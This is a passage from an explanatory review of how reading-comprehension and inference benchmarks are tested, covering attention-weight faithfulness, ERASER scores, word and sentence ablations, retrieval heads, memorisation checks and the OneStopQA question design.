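- They trained a new model to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. On film reviews it scored 0.906 F1, as good as the original, with weights that diverged from the original's by 0.405 on a scale whose maximum is 0.693.
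- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model.

A model can make the same predictions with different attention weights, so the original weights aren't the only possible account of a prediction. But the original weights contain useful information about which words matter, and the alternatives mostly don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether you want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on.

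Their experiments left out question answering, where attention may be harder to manipulate. They note that shuffling the weights disrupted predictions more on the CNN questions than on the classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried their imitation method on question answering and language inference, but couldn't make it produce different weights. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes research in which attention was more useful for explaining tasks that pair two texts. That makes sense for reading comprehension, where the model must find the part of a passage that fits a particular question. But the low correlations on the CNN questions are still a reason for caution.

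### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ERASER benchmark turns the idea of a faithful explanation into two scores. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of *p*(passage), and someone proposes that it relied on a piece of text *r*. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = *p*(passage) − *p*(passage without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(passage) − *p*(*r* alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the model is almost as confident with *r* alone as with the whole passage.

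Take the question about the lighthouse's fuel, and suppose that a model gives "whale oil" a probability of 0.90 with the whole passage. Some invented figures show how the scores work:

| Proposed evidence | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Sentences 4 and 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
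| Sentence 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sentence 4 does well on sufficiency but not on comprehensiveness, because it is redundant. Only the two sentences together do well on both measures. Without them, the model still gets 0.30 by guessing.

When a method ranks every word instead of choosing a piece of text, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. The table shows the resulting scores on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions depend on several sentences. It also shows how well each ranking agrees with the evidence people marked; higher agreement is better.

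| Ranking method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agrees best with people, but removing its top words hardly affects the model more than removing random ones, so on this dataset it is more plausible than faithful. LIME does much better on comprehensiveness, but it has an advantage because it ranks words by running the model on many altered copies of the input, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

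The MovieQA experiments tested both properties. The 71% figure measures agreement with people, and the deletion test measures comprehensiveness, using accuracy in place of probability. Attention did well on both, unlike on MultiRC. Several differences could explain this, including MovieQA's single-sentence evidence and a model that keeps sentences separate, whereas the MultiRC model used BERT, which mixes information across the whole text before the attention step that the researchers examined.

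Like other test-time ablations, both scores depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar text, which can distort them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of attention on a set of yes-or-no questions from 0.05 to 0.59 by making models respond differently to inputs with words removed. The models' F1 on normal inputs stayed at 58.4. A high score is therefore good evidence only if nobody has optimised the model or the explanation to achieve it.

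### Attention in current language models

The MovieQA model had one ranking of sentences to inspect, whereas a current language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. The heads are arranged in many layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so by the later layers the vector at any word may contain information from much of the text. Averaging all the weights gives a single ranking, but that ranking isn't very meaningful.

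One reason is the attention sink, a position that attracts a lot of attention despite having little meaning. It is usually a marker at the start of the input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this marker received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. The marker is the same in every prompt, so the model doesn't get 80% of its answer from it.

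A position's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.2. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head attends to the opening marker, whose vector is very short, and so changes almost nothing.

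They argue that this stops information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. When they replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma if they had also removed the opening marker. The sink may also contain information about the input as a whole and influence the output, according to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of the research.

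Retrieval heads are more useful for finding out where an answer came from. They attend to an earlier occurrence of the word that the model is about to produce, as if copying it from the text. According to *DySCO* (2026), they typically make up less than 5% of all heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains how to find them. Researchers plant a sentence containing the answer among irrelevant passages, ask the model about it, and count how often each head does this. Heads that score above a threshold count as retrieval heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that models with fewer, wider heads had a higher proportion of retrieval heads but a similar absolute number.

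Researchers now often follow such a search with a causal test. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified the top 5% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts text and images, and set the attention weights of those 58 heads to zero. Retrieval then failed badly at every text length and every position of the planted evidence. The controls disabled 58 random heads or, in a stricter version, random heads from the same layers. Heads identified on short inputs of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) also mattered on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, where disabling them reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and 0.0% for images.

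*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) adds another safeguard by choosing heads on one set of inputs and disabling them on another, so that a head doesn't look important just because it happened to attend to the right place in the examples used to select it. In tasks where models had to find or count items in a long list of records, the selected heads helped the models produce the next relevant item.

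These experiments have better controls than the MovieQA one, but they test whether the model needs a particular head to retrieve information, rather than whether it needs a particular sentence. The standard search for retrieval heads also relies on a single planted sentence, so it has much the same limitation as MovieQA. A head that copies an answer from one place may contribute little to combining facts from two. *DySCO* partly addresses this by using realistic long-text tasks to select heads according to how much attention they give to text relevant to the question.

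## Ten datasets with words and sentences removed or shuffled

The MovieQA deletions tested how one model used film plots. Sugawara and colleagues, whose shuffled SQuAD passages came up in the first section, used similar changes to test ten datasets. They made 12 kinds of change, each meant to remove the information that one reading skill depends on. If a model does nearly as well with the sentences in random order, for instance, the dataset is a poor test of following a text from one sentence to the next.

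### What a correct answer proves

Call the model *f*, the question with its passage *x*, and the reference answer *y*. For each skill *s*, an ablation σ removes the features of *x* that the skill needs. The rule is

if *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, then *x* is solvable without *s*

Suppose a model correctly answers that the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, and gives the same answer when the passage's five sentences are shuffled. The question is then solvable without knowing the order of the sentences. One model is enough to show this, because "solvable" only means that some way of answering exists.

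A wrong answer after the ablation proves much less, since another model might have answered correctly. In one story from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short texts, a lady "put some corn out for the squirrel to eat" and later gives it peanuts. BERT correctly answered "corn" when asked what she put out. After Sugawara and colleagues removed the function words (such as "some", "out" and "the"), BERT answered "peanuts". But "put", "corn", "squirrel" and "eat" remained, in that order, and most people could work out the answer from them, so the mistake shows a weakness in BERT rather than a need for function words.

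The rule also excludes questions the model gets wrong on the intact passage, so it works best with an accurate model.

A single correct answer to a four-option question may be luck. The published results are total scores, which also count questions that the model got wrong before the ablation and right afterwards.

An ablation may also leave in some of the information a skill relies on. To test causal reasoning, Sugawara and colleagues deleted words such as "because" and "therefore", and BERT's scores fell by an average of only 0.4%. But this removed an average of just 1.4 words from a SQuAD passage, and often the cause would still have been obvious. For example, readers can infer the cause from "The lamp went out. The oil had frozen" without a "because". The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the datasets don't test causal reasoning.

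### BERT on damaged passages

For most of the tests, Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT-large on each dataset's normal passages, then ran it on altered ones. The table shows five conditions on three of the datasets.

| Passage given to BERT | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
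| All words shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 |

Across all ten datasets, BERT kept an average of 95.4% of its original score with the sentences reordered, 78.5% with words shuffled within sentences, and 61.6% with all the words shuffled.

These averages are plain ratios, which flatter the five multiple-choice datasets. On RACE, BERT kept 76% of its accuracy when it had only one sentence (52.1/68.8), but its above-chance retention was

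R = 100 × (52.1 − 25) / (68.8 − 25) = 62

Applying the same correction to all five multiple-choice datasets lowers the three averages to about 94%, 74% and 54%. The result for sentence order hardly changes, but destroying all word order now removes nearly half the model's performance. Even 62% may be too high for RACE, because BERT scored 41.0% without any passage, as the next section discusses. With that score as the baseline, the one sentence provides about 40% of the gain from the whole passage.

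A model can combine two facts in either order, so the bottom row doesn't show that BERT uses only one sentence at a time. The lighthouse question about the first keeper's trade, for example, needs two sentences, but their order doesn't matter. Reordering sentences mainly tests whether the questions depend on things like the sequence of events or a pronoun that refers to the previous sentence. HotpotQA lost the most, 15.6%, probably because its passages consist of separate Wikipedia paragraphs. A full shuffle mixes sentences from different articles, so a reader can no longer tell which article a "he" or "the film" came from.

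The word shuffles disrupted the text more for some questions than for others. In the extractive datasets the answer has to stay in one piece, so Sugawara and colleagues cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments. Every word therefore moves separately when the answer is one word long, but with a five-word answer the text keeps much of its local grammar. RACE has no answer phrase to keep intact, so its passages were presumably shuffled most thoroughly, yet BERT's score fell less there than on SQuAD or HotpotQA.

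### One sentence chosen by word overlap

When Sugawara and colleagues gave BERT only the sentence that shared the most words with the question, it lost a quarter of its score on SQuAD. Min and colleagues' models lost nothing when given the oracle sentence, which contains the answer. The main difference is how the researchers chose the sentence, because the one with the most shared words may not contain the answer.

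An earlier study by the same group, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018), found that the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. On those questions, BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 with the whole paragraph and 82.8 with only that sentence. For the other 23.7%, cutting the paragraph down to that sentence removes the answer.

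Suppose BERT kept its full score on the 76.3% and lost everything on the rest. Its F1 would be

0.763 × 91.5 = 69.8

The actual score was 68.5, so picking the wrong sentence can account for nearly all of the loss. Some of the remaining point may come from a difference in training. Min and colleagues trained their models on single sentences, while BERT was trained on whole paragraphs and may do worse on a lone sentence because of that. This effect is probably small, since BiDAF was also trained on whole paragraphs and its score did not drop.

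The same problem makes the HotpotQA score hard to interpret. F1 fell to 16.9, which Sugawara and colleagues attribute to questions that require several sentences. But a HotpotQA passage averages 48 sentences, and word overlap often picks the wrong one in a long text. In the 2018 study, the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for only 46.3% of NewsQA questions and 20.5% of TriviaQA questions. Yet Min and colleagues judged that one sentence was enough for most answerable TriviaQA questions. The HotpotQA score would be low if the questions need several sentences, but also if they need only one and word overlap fails to find it. A later section covers how many of them need only one paragraph.

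The 2018 study also divided the questions in 12 datasets into easy and hard. A question counted as hard if the answer was not in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question, and the model scored zero when the question was cut to its first two words. On SQuAD, 15.7% of questions were hard by this definition, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2, compared with 77.2 overall. On RACE, 58.8% were hard, and the Gated Attention Reader got 23.5% of them right, compared with 42.7% overall.

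Part of that gap comes from the definition of a hard question. It excludes every question the model got right from two words, including lucky guesses, so a multiple-choice model that ignored the rest of the question would score zero on the hard set. Sugawara and colleagues therefore also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset. On SQuAD, matching words was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions but only 22% of the hard ones. The hard questions more often required outside knowledge, but fewer of them needed several sentences or clauses of the passage (17%, compared with 23% of the easy ones). On RACE, more of the hard questions needed several sentences or clauses (77%, compared with 59%).

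### Words replaced by symbols, and HotpotQA's distractors

In another of the 12 ablations, Sugawara and colleagues hid the meaning of every word by replacing each word in the passage and question with its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin Mary" became "noun 7, noun 8". A word kept its number throughout a passage but got a new one in the next, much like the names in the CNN articles. For this test, they trained BERT on the altered text, which showed which words the question and passage shared but not what any of them meant.

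BERT still scored 61.2 F1 on SQuAD when words were replaced with only 248 different symbols. One question was "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" In the passage, Mary "reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". The symbols for Mary, "appear" and 1858 occur in both the question and the passage, and BERT correctly chose the three nouns between "appeared" and 1858. On RACE, where the answer options often use different words from the passage, it scored 26.1%, barely above chance.

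On HotpotQA the symbols reduced BERT's F1 from 63.6 to 16.8. Each question in this version of the dataset comes with distractor paragraphs as well as the ones that contain the evidence. Sugawara and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the distractors:

| HotpotQA passage | Normal words | Symbols | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With distractor paragraphs | 63.6 | 16.8 | 26% |
| Without them | 76.3 | 56.4 | 74% |

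The distractors lowered BERT's score by 13 points on normal text and by 40 points on symbols. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that adding long distracting documents encourages a model to go beyond matching word patterns. This seems right, since matching patterns is probably not enough when several paragraphs resemble the question.

Length may explain some of the difference, though. BERT can take in at most 512 tokens at once, and HotpotQA passages with distractors average about 1,200, so the researchers had to split them into overlapping pieces. The two paragraphs a question needs may have ended up in different pieces. Removing the distractors shortens the passage as well as making it less confusing. Replacing them with the same amount of unrelated text could separate the two effects.

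### Training on the damaged text

A model may score lower on an altered passage because information was lost or because the text is unlike what it was trained on. To separate these effects, Sugawara and colleagues also retrained BERT on passages altered in three ways. The table shows the average share of its original score that BERT kept.

| Damage | Trained on normal passages | Trained on damaged passages |
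|---|---|---|
| Function words removed | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 78.5% | 91.8% |
| All words shuffled | 61.6% | 80.1% |

Retraining helped most where the text was least like normal text. On RACE, however, scores fell slightly in the first two conditions because training stopped before it converged. By the ablation rule, the retrained scores are better evidence of what the questions require, since they come closer to the best a model can do with the damaged text.

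However, some of these scores look too high. After retraining on HotpotQA with words shuffled within sentences, BERT scored 66.8 F1, three points more than on intact text. With every word shuffled, it scored 80.6 on SQuAD 2.0, close to its normal 81.9, but only 68.0 on SQuAD 1.1.

The way the researchers shuffled extractive passages could explain both results. They cut each passage into pieces the same length as the answer, which keeps the answer whole but splits many other names and phrases. A model trained on enough of these passages could learn to look for the phrase that is still in one piece. In SQuAD 2.0, about half the questions have no answer in the passage, so there is no phrase to keep whole. If the program cut those passages into single words, the model could recognise an unanswerable question from how thoroughly its passage was scrambled. Sugawara and colleagues don't test for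 either cue. Until someone does, the retrained shuffle scores for extractive datasets are best treated as upper limits. The scores with function words removed don't have this problem, because that ablation leaves the remaining words in order.

### Can people answer the damaged questions?

If BERT can still answer a question after words or sentences are removed or shuffled, the question may be easy enough that a person could answer it too. If a person couldn't, the model may be using a cue in the dataset that people don't notice. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 SQuAD questions and 20 RACE questions that BERT answered correctly on intact text, and judged whether a person could find a reasonable basis for answering them after each ablation.

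| Damage | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words removed | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Words replaced by symbols | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |
| All words shuffled | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |

The largest gap is on RACE with all the words shuffled. One question asks what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who calls up his students individually to give each "much admiration and a high-five". The correct option is that he praises his students one by one. After the shuffle, "individually", "admiration" and "student" are scattered through the passage. The annotators judged the question unsolvable, but BERT answered it correctly.

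With 20 questions, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 54% for people and 51% to 91% for BERT. People were also scored more strictly than BERT, because they got credit only for questions where they could point to a reason, while BERT got credit for any correct choice, including guesses. If people had guessed on the other 14 questions, they would probably have got three or four right, raising their score to almost 50%.

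That still leaves a large gap. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT exploits biases in the answer options and in how the options relate to the passage. This seems likely, given how often it can answer RACE questions without the passage. But a model may also be better than a person at matching words like "individually" and "admiration" to one option rather than the other three, which would be a crude use of the passage rather than a bias in the options.

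### Putting back what is missing

The ablation rule could also fail when a reader guesses the missing words and needs them to answer. The question then does require the skill, even though the reader succeeds without the words on the page. Sugawara and colleagues checked their 40 questions for this. After function words were removed, annotators could guess the missing words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but they never needed them to answer. They could almost never reconstruct shuffled text.

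Language models may be better than people at handling corrupted or incomplete text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean examples, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still continued the sequence correctly. When they did, their internal state when answering was usually close to the one the clean sequence produced, as if they had repaired the input. In five pretrained language models, this similarity predicted success less fully. On questions drawn from SQuAD, those models' accuracy fell steadily as more words were removed from the passage, even though the answer remained.

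*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave language models two facts and a question that depended on both. Shuffling the words of the facts made little difference to accuracy. The scores alone don't show whether the models could do without the original word order or restored it internally.

Models' scores depend much more on which words are present than on their order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models worked solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked for the answers. The models still scored between 62% and 90% when the words of each solution were shuffled, but less than 3% when they were replaced with random words. These solutions were chains of reasoning rather than reading passages, and a worked solution probably states its answer somewhere.

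The result is similar for MultiRC, one of the ten datasets, on which BERT scored 78.0% with the full passage and 74.5% without function words. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the language model gpt-6-luna on MultiRC passages cut to a quarter of their length. The model scores about 88% with the full text. It scored 80.8% when the program LLMLingua-2, which had not seen the question, removed the words it rated least important, and 68.3% when random sentences were removed. Answering "no" to everything scores 55.6%.

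LLMLingua-2 mostly deletes function words first, so it kept 48% of the content words in the evidence sentences, while random sentence deletion kept 26%. When Yao and colleagues adjusted for this difference, LLMLingua-2's advantage fell from 12.5 points to 7.3. Keeping more content words therefore explains part of the advantage, and which ones it keeps probably explains some of the rest.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting function words and punctuation consistently lowered language models' accuracy on exam questions and on a test with long texts. This fits the results for BERT, whose score also fell, by about a tenth. BERT's test was slightly easier, because a placeholder marked the position of every missing word.

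### Shortcuts or memorisation in eight language models

Large language models may have been trained on the test questions, so a model that can answer a damaged question might have memorised the original. This concern hardly applied to BERT. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorisation from the use of shortcuts by removing words from the inputs of eight language models.

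Most of their tests use language inference, where the input is a premise and a hypothesis that may follow from it or contradict it. Because these are pairs of sentences rather than passages with questions, the results are evidence about what it means when a model still performs well after an ablation, but they don't show how much of a long passage a model uses.

A model can still use a shortcut after words are removed. In an invented example, the premise is "The keeper lit the lamp every night" and the hypothesis is "The keeper never lit the lamp." Without nouns, the hypothesis becomes "The never lit the". A model can no longer tell what anyone lit, but "never" still suggests a contradiction, because the people who wrote such datasets often made contradictions by adding a negative.

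The main comparison is between MNLI, which contains many cues of this kind, and ANLI, which contains fewer because annotators wrote hypotheses that would fool strong models. The table shows how much of its above-chance performance each model keeps when all nouns are removed. The last two columns are for new items, described below.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without known cues |
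|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

RoBERTa, included for comparison, is an older and much smaller model trained specifically for the task. It shows the same contrast as most of the language models. The two versions of OLMo differ in size but show similar results.

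Memorisation could explain the contrast if the models had seen more of MNLI than of ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this in three ways:

- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen was right 29% of the time on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the three parts of ANLI.
- They measured how probable two of the models found the rarest words in each item, since a model tends to find text it has trained on less surprising. OLMo 3 32B gave the highest scores to two parts of ANLI, and Qwen showed no such pattern.
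- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact matches. Premises turned up for 21% of MNLI items and for 72%, 71% and 34% of items in the three parts of ANLI.

If anything, the models had seen more of ANLI's text, much of which comes from Wikipedia. Familiarity didn't protect individual items from the changes either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 comparisons between items whose premises were in the training data and items whose premises weren't. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven comparisons, where chance alone would produce about four, and the seven differences weren't all in the same direction. The search would have missed paraphrases, and the commercial models' training data isn't public, so those models may still have memorised items.

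The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is mixed. A simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 54.3% of MNLI items right. When nouns were removed, the accuracy of Qwen and the two OLMo models fell 2.0 to 7.5 points less on these items than on the others. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "never", their accuracy fell more on these items than on the others. The shortcut explanation predicts this reversal. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell more on these items when nouns were removed, and several other models showed no clear difference between the two groups.

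One reason may be that the classifier misses many cues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues took items that a hypothesis-only model got wrong in a similar dataset, and solved 15% of them by adding a single word from the premise. Some of the items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis count as free of shortcuts probably contain such cues.

### 368 new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made test items that could not have been in any model's training data. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. For 168 items, the models' instructions and examples came from MNLI. For another 148, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negatives in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of new articles. Fourteen volunteers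 labelled the items, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended answer.

The models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the new MNLI-style items, about as much as on MNLI or more. If memorisation were responsible for the high retention on MNLI, it should not have carried over to new items. All eight models kept less on the items without cues than on the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested this way kept more on the items without cues, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

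This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it is less clear how much the known cues explain. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each model's gap between the two kinds of item is about 8 points. Qwen's gap of 25 points is much larger than that, but DeepSeek's gap of 4 could be chance. The eight models also answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Even without the known cues, the models kept 37% to 57%, far more than most of them kept on ANLI. The new items are easy (every model got at least 93% right before the ablation), and they may contain unidentified cues.

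Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, is an exception to the usual pattern, keeping nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may help a model work out what is missing when there are few cues, but one model isn't enough to show that reasoning makes the difference. On the new items, Grok also did better on those written in MNLI's style, so it seems to use cues too. The MNLI and ANLI figures come from only 400 items per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not correct them for a preference for one label.

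A model can do well on a dataset with obvious cues and still use the information that the cues make unnecessary. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of some items so that a model relying on the rest of the input would get them wrong. Models given the full input got most of them right. The language models in the 2026 tests also scored 93% to 98% on the intact items without known cues, so they can evidently draw these inferences without such cues.

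Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran one test with real evidence passages, using 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. On recent test sets, a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording revealed little about the answers. Yet without the passages, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on a measure that ignores any general preference for "yes", most likely because they had learned much of the biology in training.

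## Exam questions answered without the passage

BERT answered 41.0% of RACE questions correctly without the passage, compared with 25% for random guessing. Exam writers have little reason to prevent this, since pupils have the passage in front of them. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) wrote multiple-choice questions intended to be harder to guess and compared them with RACE.

### Four options tied to the text

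Their dataset, OneStopQA, has 486 questions on 30 *Guardian* articles from a website for learning English. Each article comes in its original form and in two simplified versions. Each paragraph has three questions, and the paragraphs average about 126 words. RACE passages are much longer, averaging 232 words in the middle-school exams and 354 in the high-school exams.

Each question has four options, and the scheme specifies how each option relates to the paragraph. One paragraph reports that Bolivia has won an exemption from a 1961 drugs convention, "the framework that governs international drugs policy", so that its indigenous people may chew coca leaves. It adds that Bolivia had considered the convention contrary to its new constitution. The question is "What was the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs?"

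| Option | Relation to the paragraph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, and based on a marked stretch of text called the critical span | Regulating international policy on drugs |
| B | A plausible misunderstanding of the critical span | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves |
| C | Refers to a different marked stretch, the distractor span | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
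| D | Sounds plausible but has no support in the paragraph | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

Someone who finds the right sentence but misreads it will probably choose option B, so finding the evidence isn't enough to answer correctly. Option D matters most when the paragraph is missing, because a drugs treaty could easily deal with extradition.

Other rules stop the form of the options from giving the answer away. The options should be similar in length, the correct one should not copy the critical span, and B should preferably not be the opposite of A. Berzak and colleagues also had people guess the answers before reading the paragraph, which exposed questions that were too easy to guess.

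### What RoBERTa and people can guess

Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately for each condition in the table below. The human scores come from crowdworkers, who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

| Available text | RACE, RoBERTa | RACE, people | OneStopQA, RoBERTa | OneStopQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 82.9% | 74.8% | 86.0% | 80.7% |
| Question and options | 47.1% | 39.3% | 37.2% | 31.9% |
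| Passage and options | 60.8% | – | 68.8% | – |
| Options only | 40.0% | – | 34.7% | – |

(Crowdworkers don't always pay attention. Twelve students tested in a laboratory scored 84.7% on RACE and 95.3% on OneStopQA with the passage.)

Berzak and colleagues write that 22% of RoBERTa's performance on RACE could come from patterns in the questions and answers. That figure is almost certainly 47.1 minus 25, which is 22 percentage points above chance and not 22% of the performance. As a share of RoBERTa's full accuracy, it is 27% (22.1/82.9). The above-chance retention is higher still:

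R = 100 × (47.1 − 25) / (82.9 − 25) = 38

On OneStopQA, R is 20. The scheme therefore roughly halves what RoBERTa retains without the passage, but doesn't bring it down to chance.

Berzak and colleagues also report that RoBERTa can answer nearly half of RACE's questions correctly without the passage. Some of those answers are lucky guesses. With the same correction for guessing as in the last-sentence test on CBT, the model could work out about 29% of the answers on RACE and 16% on OneStopQA.

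Without the passage, most of RoBERTa's advantage over chance on RACE comes from the answer options. It scores 15 points above chance when given only the options, and adding the question raises its score by only seven more. The teachers who wrote the exams must have worded right and wrong answers differently, but the experiment doesn't identify how.

People seem to guess differently from RoBERTa. RoBERTa and the crowdworkers both guessed correctly on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions, close to the 18.5% (0.471 × 0.393) and 11.9% (0.372 × 0.319) expected if their successes were unrelated. The questions that RoBERTa could guess were evidently no easier than the others for people. Berzak and colleagues suspect that it had learned statistical regularities that people can't easily see. People were more drawn to option D, which often appeals to general knowledge.

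OneStopQA is a weaker test than RACE when RoBERTa has the passage but not the question. The paragraph always supports option A and never supports D, so a model can often answer correctly by choosing the option that fits the text best. Without the question, RoBERTa chose D only 2.4% of the time, but its choices of C rose from 3.0% to 13.3%. The question mainly helped it rule out statements that were about the paragraph but didn't answer what was asked.

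### Removing the critical span

The marked spans allow a more precise test than withholding the whole paragraph. The table shows how often RoBERTa chose each option after training on different parts of the text.

| Text supplied with the question | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 86.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Critical span only | 87.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Paragraph without the critical span | 41.1% | 20.6% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
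| No paragraph | 37.2% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 23.9% |

In OneStopQA, the critical span averages 38 words, or about 30% of the paragraph, and RoBERTa did as well with it as with the whole text. Given only the other 70%, the model scored just four points higher than with no paragraph. The marked evidence is therefore close to both sufficient and necessary, which is unusual for annotated evidence. This also means the questions can't test whether a model uses the whole paragraph.

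Berzak and colleagues were puzzled that RoBERTa chose C, a wrong answer, less often when only the critical span was removed than when the whole paragraph was. The model may have learned this in training. Without the critical span, the text often supports C and seldom supports A, the correct answer, so the model can learn that an option with obvious support is wrong. This would also explain the four extra points of accuracy, since ruling out C leaves fewer options to guess from.

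### Showing part of the passage

*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) measured how accuracy changes as a model gets more of the passage. On RACE++, which adds college-level questions to RACE, an ensemble of three ELECTRA models scored 86.8% with the passage. A version trained without passages scored 59.1%, retaining 55% of the above-chance accuracy.

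Raina and colleagues then gave the normally trained system the same percentage of every passage, raising it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line, and they conclude that the information needed to answer is spread evenly through the passages.

That is true of the questions taken together, but each question may still depend on one small part of the passage. Suppose a question needs a single sentence that is equally likely to be anywhere. A model given a share *τ* of the passage gets that sentence with probability *τ*, so average accuracy rises in a straight line as *τ* increases. If the question needs two sentences in unrelated places, the probability of getting both is *τ*². Half the passage is then enough for only 25% of such questions, and accuracy rises slowly at first and faster later. The straight line on RACE++ looks more like the first case, although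 two neighbouring sentences would give much the same result as one. Raina and colleagues found a slow start on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, and suggest that its evidence is more scattered.

For recorded debate speeches, the curve rose sharply and then levelled off. The question there is whether the speaker supports or opposes a motion, so guessing gets 50%, and so did the system trained without passages. With the first fifth of the transcript it scored 64.5%, about the same as the 65.0% it got with everything. The last fifth gave 52.5%. People tend to announce their side at the beginning. (There were only 200 speeches, and the system's input limit had already cut off about half of a typical one.)

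### Passages cut to the relevant sentences

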